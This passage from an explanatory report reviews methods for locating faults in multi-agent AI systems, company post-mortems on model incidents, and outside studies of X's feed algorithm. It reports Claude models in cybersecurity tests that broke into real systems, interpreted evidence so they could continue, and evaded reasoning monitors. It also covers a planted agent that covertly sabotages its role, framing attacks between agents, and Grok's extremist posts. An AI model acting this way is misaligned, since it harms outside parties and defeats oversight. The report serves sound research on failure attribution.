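A judge may fail because the log lacks the evidence. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it read. If an agent ignores a customer's deadline, it may have overlooked the deadline, or the orchestrator (the agent that assigns the work) may have left it out of the instructions. A reader can't tell which happened from the outputs alone. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of Who&When cases, developers could not reliably find the fault from the log.

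TraceElephant contains 220 failed runs of three systems, with each component's full input, its prompts and tool results, and a runnable copy of the system. Chen and colleagues varied how much of this record they gave to the same judge, which could look up any part of what it received. With the full record, the judge identified the faulty component in 66% of cases and the faulty step in 30%, compared with 54% and 17% when it had only the outputs. Better logging therefore nearly doubled the judge's step accuracy.

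When the judge could rerun the system from the steps it suspected, step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more cases. Rerunning helped much less than complete logs did, at least with these simple single-step checks.

Magentic-One's decisive errors cluster in the early steps, where the orchestrator plans and assigns the work, but the judge was worst at finding them there. It found 8% of decisive errors in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last third. An auditor who relies on such a judge will tend to overlook the part of the run where most decisive errors occur.

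The best way to read a log also depends on the log. On TraceElephant, the judge found the right step in 28% of cases when it read the whole log at once and in 17% when it read step by step. On Who&When, reading step by step worked better. Chen and colleagues suggest that their more detailed logs became too long for the judge to process as steps were repeatedly added.

Another approach is to train a model specifically for the task. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) represents each step as a vector that draws separately on the steps before it, which help to show whether it was a mistake, and the steps after it, which show its consequences. On the TracerTraj dataset, ASCon identified the faulty agent in 81% of cases and the faulty step in 63%, compared with 68% and 22% for prompting a language model step by step. ASCon's 63% can't be compared with EMFA's 50%, because the logs differ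 and ASCon was first trained on labelled examples.

### Planting a fault and asking the agents

Experimenters can avoid disputes over labels by planting the fault themselves. Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, replays the successful beginning of a run and then inserts an error, according to *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026). But planted faults may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

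In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) planted faults in two systems. One simulates a clinic that treats children with walking difficulties, and the other simulates a trading firm with twelve agents. For example, the clinic's diagnosing doctor misreports a patient's pain, and the trading firm's news analyst invents a corporate scandal.

POIROT has the agents find the fault themselves. Each reviews its own conduct and the others', then votes in private. The researchers compared this with a single judge reading the whole log, and with a version in which the agents read one another's reviews before voting. The table shows how often each method found the agent at fault in 102 runs of the trading firm.

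| Model | Single judge | Independent votes | Votes after sharing reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54% | 85% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33% | 83% | 34% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 40% | 67% | 54% |

Sharing reviews did so much damage because most of them mentioned a harmless oddity in the trading data: financial results dated later than the simulated day. After reading the reviews, many agents kept their own suspect but also accused the analyst who handled those results. That analyst then received as many votes as the real culprit. Letting the agents question one another undid only part of the damage and cost four to six times as much as independent voting. An auditor who uses several model judges should collect all their verdicts before showing any judge the others' verdicts.

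The comparison with the single judge somewhat favors POIROT. Its tally selects exactly as many faulty components as the experimenters planted, a number that a real auditor would not know, while the single judge could name several components or none.

The single judge also tended to miss faults involving the doctor, the first agent in the clinic's pipeline. In 60 such trials per model, the judge identified the exact set of faulty components twice, once or never, depending on the model. POIROT did so 15 times with each model. The judge typically attributed the fault to a later component or reported no fault, much as TraceElephant's judge missed early errors.

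### Well-formed output from bad evidence

In *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, Rahman (2026) planted the fault in the evidence instead of in an agent. GLM-5.2 ran all three stages of the pipeline. The first made a decision about a consumer complaint, the second audited the decision, and the third handled escalation. Each of 60 cases ran four times, once with clean evidence and once each with over-compressed, incomplete and contradictory evidence.

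Degrading the evidence raised the share of outputs with the required format from 48% to 72% across the three stages combined, but the share that Rahman counted as successful fell from 48% to zero. Software that checked only the format would therefore have passed more outputs when the evidence was worse.

The audit stage flagged degraded evidence in all 141 of its well-formed outputs on degraded cases, though six of those outputs were also marked for false assurance. The escalation stage then produced well-formed outputs for 112 cases but recovered none of them.

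An output counted as successful if it had the right format and the model marked it as valid. Zero success therefore means that GLM-5.2 never marked a degraded case as valid, which is what a careful reviewer would want. The weakness lies in what followed, because a warning can't restore a missing fact unless a later stage can return to the source, and it is useless if the next program checks only the format. The study covers one model and one run, and more than half of the outputs were malformed even with clean evidence.

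### Rerunning the agent

An explanation of a failure can sound convincing and still be wrong, so Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, test explanations by acting on them. Their agents work in the simulated back office of an online retailer, where the late-delivery example would be a typical task. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The software restores the exact state before that step, carries out the replacement, and lets the original agent continue five times. The score is

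causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action.

The second term is a control. Agents sometimes succeed on a second try even when they repeat their original action, so subtracting that success rate keeps it from counting in favor of the diagnosis. If the agent succeeds four times out of five after the replacement and once out of five after its original action, the repair scores 60 percentage points.

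Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 models, with 51.3 points on 62 failures that averaged 66 steps. No difference between any two models was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any model, possibly because they needed more than one fix.

Scoring by reruns also removes the shortcut of always naming the last step. Canale and Soulis cite Naagarajan and Streif, who found that this guess was right 67% to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks. Where a rerun could confirm the decisive step, the same guess did little better than chance. In ReplayRCA, forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points.

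A good repair can be made somewhere other than where the fault began, as with the image captioner's reranker. Making the shop's agent open the current policy at step 40 could fix the run, and that repair would earn full credit even though the error happened at step 6.

Canale and Soulis also had five models supervise recorded runs as they unfolded. Each model could replace one action before it became irreversible. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing finished runs but was the weakest supervisor, so a company can't assume that a model good at explaining failures would have prevented them.

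The retailer can be restored exactly because it is entirely simulated. A real agent may have sent emails or moved money, which may be impossible to undo, and its language model may answer differently next time. To account for this randomness, *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples a step from the same model and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes, but it validates this method only on synthetic cases.

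### Sharing responsibility between agents

Blaming a single agent is often too simple, so Du and Chen designed Audita to assign each agent a degree of responsibility. Every agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on, so that nobody can forge an entry unnoticed. Audita discards commands that didn't affect the outcome. It then looks for the smallest changes to the remaining commands that would have prevented the harm, and reruns the events with those changes to check.

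Audita also checks each agent's conduct against a list of registered duties. For instance, an agent that combines other agents' answers may have a duty to follow a stated rule, and a supervisor may have a duty to order a halt. Audita labels an agent culpable only if it broke a duty and the outcome depended on what it did or failed to do.

To test this, Du and Chen built CulpaBench, a set of simulated robot accidents modelled on 42 public accident records. Because the simulator is deterministic, they can rerun each accident exactly and calculate every agent's true degree. A method's error is the sum of the differences between the degrees it reports and the true ones. For example, if two commands would each have caused the accident on its own, each has a degree of 1/2. A test that removes one command at a time gives both a degree of 0, so its error is 1.

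| Situation | Audita | Model judge, whole log | One change at a time | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sufficient causes | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| A second command that had no effect | 0 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| A command overtaken by another cause | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| A required halt that nobody ordered | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| A chain of delegation | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The first two situations leave identical written records. They differ only in whether the second command physically took effect, so no method that uses only the text can get both right.

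Model judges also tend to blame innocent parties. In accidents for which nobody was responsible, they named someone in every run, although the prompt offered "none" as an answer. In another set, a worker was hurt because the supervisor had not ordered a halt before maintenance. The judges blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs unless the prompt listed the supervisor as a suspect.

Audita's perfect score is measured against true degrees that follow the same definition Audita computes. The table is therefore good evidence that the program works and that the other methods depart from this definition, but it can't show that the definition matches what a court or the public would call responsibility.

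In a harder test on real language-model errors, Du and Chen had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier work on school mathematics problems, with some planted faults. Audita's average error was 0.159 without access to the correct answers, compared with 0.223 for Shapley values and 0.589 for a model judge. On the smallest model they tried, however, Shapley values were more accurate, with an error of 0.041 against 0.111 for Audita.

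In at least 95% of the failures, a solver and the aggregator shared responsibility, because the aggregator had a duty that, if performed, would have stopped the solver's error. A benchmark with one label per log has to omit one of them. Du and Chen found signs of the same problem in Who&When, where in 58.7% of logs a checker or orchestrator stayed silent during the decisive error and did not receive the label.

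Separating causation from culpability also protects agents from being framed. A malicious agent can choose to issue a harmful command only if an innocent agent has sent a message, so that the harm depends on the innocent agent. In 600 simulated attacks of this kind, the innocent agent always had the highest possible degree of causal responsibility, but Audita never found it culpable, because it had broken no duty.

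These advantages depend on reruns. On the Who&When logs, which nobody can rerun, a version of Audita that only reads logs identified the right agent in 41% of cases, compared with 41% to 51% for judges using the same model. Audita can offer only statistical support for closed models hosted by a vendor, because exact reruns aren't possible.

### A mistaken step or a wrong objective

These benchmarks are mostly about finding where an agent departed from its task. No stage of the bank's help assistant departed from its task, but a judge looking for a mistake might well blame the language model, because its answer is the first text that is visibly wrong.

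In the trading-firm fault that comes closest to testing a wrong objective, the "Bull Researcher" appears to make the case for investing, as its role requires, while systematically undermining it. The full version of POIROT, in which the agents share reviews and question one another, identified this agent in only 3 of 51 runs, and the single judge almost never did. An agent pursuing the wrong aim may write nothing that looks out of place, whereas one that invents a scandal leaves a false statement in the log for others to find.

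A related limitation of Audita is that it measures agents against their registered duties, so it clears an agent that faithfully follows a bad duty. When Du and Chen kept the events the same and changed only the duties, the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. Whoever writes the duties has great influence over the verdict, so an auditor should examine the duties as closely as the log.

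Repeated runs can help tell a slip from a wrong objective. A slip should appear in only some runs, while a wrong objective should push many different tasks in the same direction. But a lack of ability can look like a wrong objective, since an agent that can't read handwritten dates will fail on them every time. The auditor can tell these two apart by changing one thing at a time and rerunning the tasks. If a more capable model with the old instructions still fails, and the old model with new instructions succeeds, the instructions are the likelier cause.

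## What incident reports show about faults between stages

Researchers use benchmark logs and planted faults to test how well a method finds errors they already know about. Incident reports describe failures in products that people were using, and many trace the failure to a component that agent benchmarks leave out, such as a search index, a server, or the code that assembles a prompt.

In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) collected 150 such incidents. Ninety-seven come from the public post-mortems and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, two toolkits for building products on language models. The other 53 come from anonymous company reports gathered between January 2024 and December 2025. An incident qualified if it involved at least two interacting AI components, had a documented root cause, and either affected users or triggered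 an alert to an engineer. Cloud outages counted only if the system's design had made them worse.

Two researchers independently recorded where each failure began, how it spread, and how long it went unnoticed. They then merged their notes into 23 failure modes. Their agreement, corrected for chance, reached 0.84 out of 1 only after two rounds of reconciling differences. The table gives the three most common modes in each category, as shares of all 150 incidents.

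| Where the failure began | Incidents | Most common modes |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | Outdated or mismatched index (10.7%); questions that no longer resemble the documents (7.3%); malicious text in the context (4.0%) |
| Generation | 31 | Invented answers from noisy context (8.0%); broken output format (5.3%); safety bypass through the context (4.0%) |
| Tools | 29 | One slow tool holding up the rest (6.7%); changed data format (5.3%); tools gaining excess permissions (4.0%) |
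| Orchestration | 28 | Endless retries or loops (6.0%); agents starved of resources (5.3%); failed tasks piling up (4.0%) |
| Integration | 24 | Wrong data type between components (5.3%); mismatched text encoding (4.7%); exhausted rate limits (3.3%) |

The eight rarer modes account for the remaining 24 incidents.

At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt the search index with a new embedding model, but the old model still encoded the questions. The average similarity between questions and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The retriever still returned the usual number of documents, and the generator wrote fluent answers from irrelevant text for nine days, until a user complained. About half of the 150 incidents were silent failures, in which every health check passed while the output was wrong. On average, it took 4.2 days to notice a silent failure and 12 minutes to notice a crash.

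### How far to trust the figures

The percentages are shares of the reports that Paul and Nandy found, so they are weak evidence of how often products fail in each way. Nearly two-thirds of the reports come from open-source projects, and the company reports come from a few organisations. Other samples give quite different results. Paul and Nandy cite a study of 156 serious incidents at services that run AI models, in which the software running the model caused 60% of the incidents. Even if the 150 incidents were a random sample, the figure for retrieval would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, which is more than its lead over generation.

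The categories also depend on a judgment about which stage is to blame. When a generator invents an answer from noisy context, the incident counts as a generation failure, although Paul and Nandy observe that generation failures often stem from poor retrieval. Counting those 12 incidents as retrieval failures would raise retrieval's share from a quarter to a third.

Failures that nobody noticed can't appear in the collection, so the true average for silent failures is probably longer than 4.2 days. The collection also leaves out failures that nobody could explain. None of the 15 modes in the table is an instruction, weight or cost target that worked as its author intended. Bad objectives could still be common, because a stage that meets its objective rarely triggers an alert.

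At least one of the incidents can't have happened as described. A confidence threshold of 0.85 supposedly became 0.85000000000000001 on its way between Python and TypeScript, failed a test for exact equality, and caused the system to drop 23% of its results. Both languages normally store such numbers in a 64-bit format, in which these two are the same number, so the test would have passed. The system may well have dropped the results for some other reason, but outsiders can't check because the account doesn't identify the system.

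Paul and Nandy also tested remedies. They built a pipeline with six components, designed one fault for each of the 23 modes, and ran each fault 100 times with and without each remedy. With a "circuit breaker", which stops calls to a component after five failures in 30 seconds, a fault reached an average of 0.4 components instead of 3.8. Quality checks between stages caught 73% of silent failures. Systems with at least three remedies recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, versus 28.7 minutes for systems with only basic monitoring. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that basic monitoring is a weak baseline, since many teams already retry failed calls after increasing delays.

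These results show that the remedies can work on faults the researchers designed, in one test system. They are weaker evidence that the remedies would work on faults nobody anticipated. One of the quality checks requires an average similarity of at least 0.62 between the question and the retrieved text, which would have caught the mismatched index. Another requires the answer to agree with that text. The bank's wrong answer about card payments could pass both checks, because the page on cash withdrawals abroad resembles the question and the answer reports that page accurately.

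### Five cases from three companies

Company post-mortems cover fewer failures but usually give dates and name a specific change. In the cases below, the fault lay at least partly outside the main model. The times run from the first harmful change (for GPT-5, the launch) to the company's fullest account.

| Case | Symptom | First explanation | Stage finally named | Time | Kind of cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
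| Grok, May 2025 | Unprompted talk of "white genocide" | Unauthorised change to the prompt | Prompt | Under two days | Objective |
| Grok, July 2025 | Antisemitic posts | Too compliant with users | Code that adds instructions | Four days | Objective, let in by a malfunction |
| ChatGPT, August 2025 | GPT-5 seemed weak | Broken router | Router | One day | Malfunction, perhaps also a setting |
| Claude, August 2025 | Worse answers, stray foreign characters | Two bugs | Request routing, server settings, word selection | Six weeks | Three malfunctions |
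| Claude Code, March 2026 | Forgetful, weaker coding | None at first; reports resembled normal variation | Default effort, caching, prompt | Seven weeks | Two objectives, one malfunction |

### Instructions that reached Grok

Users of X can ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, to comment on a post. On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within hours and that, late the next day, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt. xAI said the change had bypassed its review process, according to the statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

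The public evidence is thin but consistent with this explanation. The behaviour started and stopped suddenly, and two computer scientists told the news site 404 Media that editing the prompt is how someone would change a chatbot in a hurry. Grok's replies included a supposed copy of the new instruction, but Platformer warns that chatbots make such things up. xAI did not say who made the change, but it promised to publish Grok's prompts and stop employees from editing them without review.

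Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler. Musk first said it had been "too compliant to user prompts". Two days later, xAI instead blamed an update to code upstream of the model, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The update had added discarded instructions to Grok's input and was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. Engineers tested the instructions and blamed three lines. One described Grok as unafraid to offend the politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

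The update was a malfunction, since nobody had meant to use those lines. But someone had once written them, and a model that follows them in an extremist thread will write engaging replies in an extremist tone. The safeguards xAI promised in May may not have prevented this. A rule against unreviewed edits to the prompt doesn't necessarily cover the code that assembles it, and anyone reading the published prompt presumably wouldn't have seen the added lines.

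Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, gave a rival explanation, that xAI had changed the public prompt over the 4 July weekend to tell Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The timing favours xAI's account, because the worst posts came within a day of the code update. But the two sets of instructions may have worked together, and xAI's statement includes no experimental results that would settle this. According to The Decoder, New York Times tests found that by 11 July xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the political right on more than half of the questions, so deliberate prompt changes were affecting Grok in the same week as the accidental one.

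The incident then caused another through a different stage. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in a July post by the software developer Willison (2025), Grok 4 gave its surname as "MechaHitler" because it had no surname, searched the web, and found a viral meme about its own earlier posts. The bad text came from retrieval, but xAI responded by changing the prompt.

### Weaker answers are harder to trace

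Grok's posts were so odd that people suspected the prompt almost immediately. When the only symptom is worse answers, users may not be able to tell whether the cause is a broken server, a misrouted request or deliberate cost-cutting.

For example, the day after GPT-5 launched, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said ChatGPT's new router had been out of action for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). In the same statement, reproduced in an August post by Willison (2025), he said OpenAI was also adjusting the router's "decision boundary" so that users would get the right model more often. Some weak answers may therefore have come from a router that was working as designed. Altman didn't say how many requests were affected, so outsiders can't tell how much each cause contributed.

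OpenAI removed the router for free users that December, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to cost. A free user with a hard question could get a quick, poor answer because of a malfunction in August or a policy in December. A record of which model answered could look the same in both cases, so an auditor would also need to know that day's routing rule.

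Anthropic's Claude had three malfunctions at once in the same summer. Users began complaining in early August 2025. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a status page, named two bugs. Eight days later, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* named three:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of its requests until a routine change to load balancing on 29 August, and 16% in the worst hour two days later. A user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had a much worse time than the average suggests.
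- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally made very unlikely words probable, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers.
- Also in late August, new code for choosing the next word exposed a compiler bug that could discard the most probable one.

The compiler bug had existed for some time without visible harm. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a related problem, and the workaround happened to hide this bug too. They removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the cause of the related problem. A reviewer who looked only at the August change could easily have approved it, since it did repair the fault it was meant to repair.

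The evidence for the compiler bug is strongest for Claude Haiku 3.5, where engineers saw its effects. They also wrote a short program that reproduced the bug. For Opus 3 they relied on user reports that fitted the bug. They could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4 but undid the change there too. Anthropic says the delay happened because its tests were too noisy, Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, and privacy controls kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. It also says it never lowers quality because of demand. The technical detail makes malfunctions a convincing explanation for these faults, but outsiders can't confirm the broader claim about demand.

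### When a cost target and a bug look alike

In spring 2026, both objectives and malfunctions contributed to problems in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes.

On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen. On 26 March it began to clear old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour, to make them cheaper to resume. A bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. On 16 April a new line in the prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more.

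All three changes were meant to save time or computing. The effort setting and the word limit worked as designed, but the change that cleared old reasoning did not. The company discovered the harm from the word limit by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Several weeks of earlier testing had shown no problems.

Anthropic also writes that it never intentionally degrades its models. But it lowered the default effort to medium, and told users about the tradeoff, after its own tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much shorter waits. The statement is true only if lowering a default doesn't count as degrading the model, which many users would dispute.

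Some outside evidence supports the users' complaints in this case. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. The company still needed its own records and tests to identify the three changes.

### A fault shared by the model and its environment

Most cases so far have a cause that can be traced to a particular stage. In four incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompt described their environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

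Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) called the first three incidents closer to a "harness and operational failure" than a failure of the model's alignment. The harness is the software that runs a model and its tools. The models had often written that the systems they reached were simulated, and Anthropic took this as evidence of what the models believed.

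Six weeks later Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It now also faulted the models for tending to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and for pursuing the task recklessly. The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5. When investigators showed separate copies of that model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to be a sign of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that judgment in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions.

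The investigators also reran the model from several points mid-incident with altered evidence. From one of these points, clearer signs of the real internet raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at around 45%. An explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from continuing by its original route, although in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

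By the but-for test, the environment and the model were each responsible. Anthropic believes that a properly isolated environment would have prevented the incidents. A model that stopped at the first strong signs of a real target would also have prevented the harm. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1, so finding one cause does not rule out the other. The open connection was a malfunction, while the model's recklessness is closer to an objective, because the model put completing the task ahead of avoiding possible harm.

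The prompt also contributed. Besides the false statement about internet access, it set no limits on which systems the model could attack. When investigators inserted a reminder of such limits just before a harmful action, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns. When they inserted the reminder three turns earlier, the model stopped in 40%.

When investigators reran one of the models, an internal research model, it usually carried on, although in the original run it had stopped by itself once it realised its target was real. In July the company had cautiously suggested that newer models might respond better, but the original run may have been luck.

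Adding another stage may not prevent this kind of fault. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them, too, to treat everything as simulated. Its monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

The assessment has limits. The reruns began partway through the transcript, so earlier misconduct in it may have encouraged more. Language models graded most of the results. The company searched its training data but found no single root cause for the biased reasoning.

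### Where a company's own investigation stops

In July, Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that a company can fix in a day, but in September it corrected its account and blamed the model's own tendencies. If the investigation had ended in July, it would have looked complete to outsiders.

xAI's account of July 2025 may have stopped early in the same way. The company called the cause independent of the language model behind Grok, yet the added lines did not ask for praise of Hitler, and another model might have refused to give it. xAI could test this by sending the same instructions and the same posts to several models. If only Grok responded that way, the model and the upstream code would share the fault.

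Companies also leave out facts that an auditor would need. In early 2026, Microsoft 365's Copilot Chat used emails labeled confidential, which a rule should have kept from it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that customers raised the problem on 21 January and that Microsoft, in a 3 February advisory, blamed a "code issue" affecting sent and draft messages. The fault was in a filter ahead of the model, so a test of the model alone would have missed it. According to TechInformed, public copies of the incident record don't disclose when the defect began or how many customers and emails it affected. Without a start date, nobody outside Microsoft can match the fault to a particular change.

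Outsiders depend on the company to answer their questions. In July 2025, US lawmakers asked xAI what checks it had added after the May incident and whether tests before either update had given any warning (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2025). Even reviewers with inside access may be unable to show their evidence. The evaluation group METR could share its main conclusions in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

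What companies publish also depends on what others notice. Users' complaints prompted the investigations of Claude's weaker answers, and Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity tests only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic's first review covered about 141,000 test runs but missed others that also had internet access. It found those in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and they contained the fourth incident, from January.

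## What studies from outside can and cannot locate

Companies choose what their incident reports disclose, so researchers also study products from outside, where they can see what users receive but not what passes between the stages. Suppose a user of X never sees a local photographer's picture of a flooded street. At least three histories would explain its absence:

| | Retrieved? | Passed the filters? | Place after ranking | In the feed? |
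|---|---|---|---|---|
| History A | No | – | – | No |
| History B | Yes | No | – | No |
| History C | Yes | Yes | 60th | No |

An outsider sees only the last column and may not be able to tell the three histories apart with a simple experiment. If the user follows the photographer and the picture then appears, all three are still possible, because in X's code following an author changes the post's candidate source, score and visibility checks at once.

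Collecting more feeds doesn't solve the problem either. For any kind of post,

chance of being shown = chance of retrieval × chance of passing the filters × chance of ranking high enough,

where each chance applies to the posts that got through the step before. Rates of 50%, 80% and 25% give a 10% chance of being shown, but so do rates of 20%, 100% and 50%. A million feeds would measure the 10% very precisely without showing which set of rates is right. Li and colleagues could separate the parts of their recommender because they ran it themselves.

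Outside studies can still show that a system, or part of one, has an effect. How precisely they can locate the source of that effect depends on what differs between the feeds they compare.

### Switching the whole algorithm on or off

In summer 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without X's cooperation. They randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

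Among the 1,206 people who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more, and their views on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Their party allegiance and their hostility towards the other party did not measurably change. Among the 3,759 people who had started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no significant effect on political views.

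This experiment measures the effect of the whole system. The algorithmic feed adds posts from accounts the user does not follow, hides some posts and reorders the rest, while the chronological feed does none of this. Because users were randomly assigned to a feed, the experiment is good evidence that the combination changed people's views, but it can't show how much of the effect came from retrieval, filtering or ranking.

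Some participants also donated data by running a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds, then uploading the file. News organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feeds and 11.3% in the algorithmic ones. Gauthier and colleagues describe this as the algorithm demoting news, which is accurate for the system as a whole. But even if the ranker treated news like everything else, the share of news would fall to about 11% if 58% of the places in the algorithmic feed went to accounts the user did not follow, none of them news organisations. Comparing only posts from followed accounts would rule out this explanation, but it would still not separate the effects of filtering and ranking.

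Switching the algorithm on and switching it off did not have mirror-image effects, which suggests that leave-one-out tests can miss part of what a component does. People who tried the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists, and the chronological feed draws on the accounts a person follows. Gauthier and colleagues compared what the chronological feeds would contain and found that the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm. Switching the algorithm off could not undo this part of its effect, because users still followed those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues note that people who choose a chronological feed may also differ from others in unmeasured ways, which could explain some of the asymmetry.

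Their results apply to the system that X ran in 2023. X has since replaced it, and a platform can change its algorithm during a study without telling anyone.

### Code on one side, view counts on the other

After the murder of three girls in Southport, England, in July 2024, false claims about the killer spread on X and racist riots followed. Amnesty International's *UK: Technical Explainer on X's Recommender System and the 2024 Racist Riots* (2025) combined a reading of X's 2023 code with counts of how many people saw certain posts, and concluded that X's design had contributed to human rights harms.

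The code gives evidence about a single stage. Its weights favoured posts likely to draw replies, and it multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by roughly four when shown to their followers and roughly two when shown to other users. Amnesty found nothing in the ranker that assessed whether a post was false or harmful. These objectives could plausibly have favoured inflammatory posts.

The view counts reflect the combined effects of the whole product and everything users did with it. One post urging people to set fire to hotels housing asylum seekers got 310,000 views, although its author had fewer than 9,000 followers. Amnesty thinks the algorithm probably played some part, but a hundred reposts by accounts with 10,000 followers each could have put the post in front of up to a million people even in chronological feeds. Amnesty acknowledges that resharing and heightened activity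 during a crisis also raise views, and says the public code is not enough to reconstruct how X ranked or filtered posts during the riots.

Amnesty is less convincing when it argues that the penalty for reports takes effect only after users have reported a post. The penalty applies to predicted reports, as in X's newer code, so it could lower a post's score before anyone had reported it. Whether it did so here depends on how well the model predicted reports, which nobody outside X can check.

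The evidence therefore supports a finding that the design was risky. To show how much the ranker contributed, X would have to release how many of each post's views came from recommendations to strangers, from reposts, from search and from trending topics. Amnesty wrote to X with questions in July 2025 and got no reply.

### Adding a last stage

Researchers can also change a feed themselves. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues gave 1,256 people a browser extension that reordered their X feeds before they saw them (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). A language model scored political posts for eight kinds of partisan hostility and antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved any post that showed at least four of them.

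After three days without changes, the extension moved such posts down for some people and added more for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds. A week later, on a 100-point scale, people who had seen fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and those who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder.

This is a clean test of a reranker that the researchers added at the end of X's pipeline, but it doesn't show whether X's own ranker promotes hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues suspect that it does, because political posts got more engagement than other posts. But among political posts, the hostile ones got no more engagement than the moderate ones, which weakens that inference. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect of X's algorithm on hostility between parties. The two studies' results are compatible, since a reranker built to change an outcome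 may do so even if the existing system has little effect on it.

For the group that saw more hostile posts, the intervention was closer to adding a new candidate source. The researchers could not access X's full stock of posts, so they took the extra ones from other participants' feeds.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger version for six months on Facebook, Reddit and X. They assigned 9,386 people to an unchanged feed or one of five new rankers, which worked on the top 30 to 50 items each platform served. The rankers did not all change the same stages. The last column gives the change in an index of hostility between parties, in standard deviations.

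| Ranker | What it did | What it added to the pipeline | Change in hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved constructive posts up | Reranker | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved hostile posts down | Reranker | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | Candidate source, filter and reranker | Not significant |
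| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | Candidate source, filter and reranker | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 outlets, up to 15% of the feed | Candidate source and placement rule | −0.044 |

Across all five, hostility fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The effect is small, and participants also reported slightly worse experiences.

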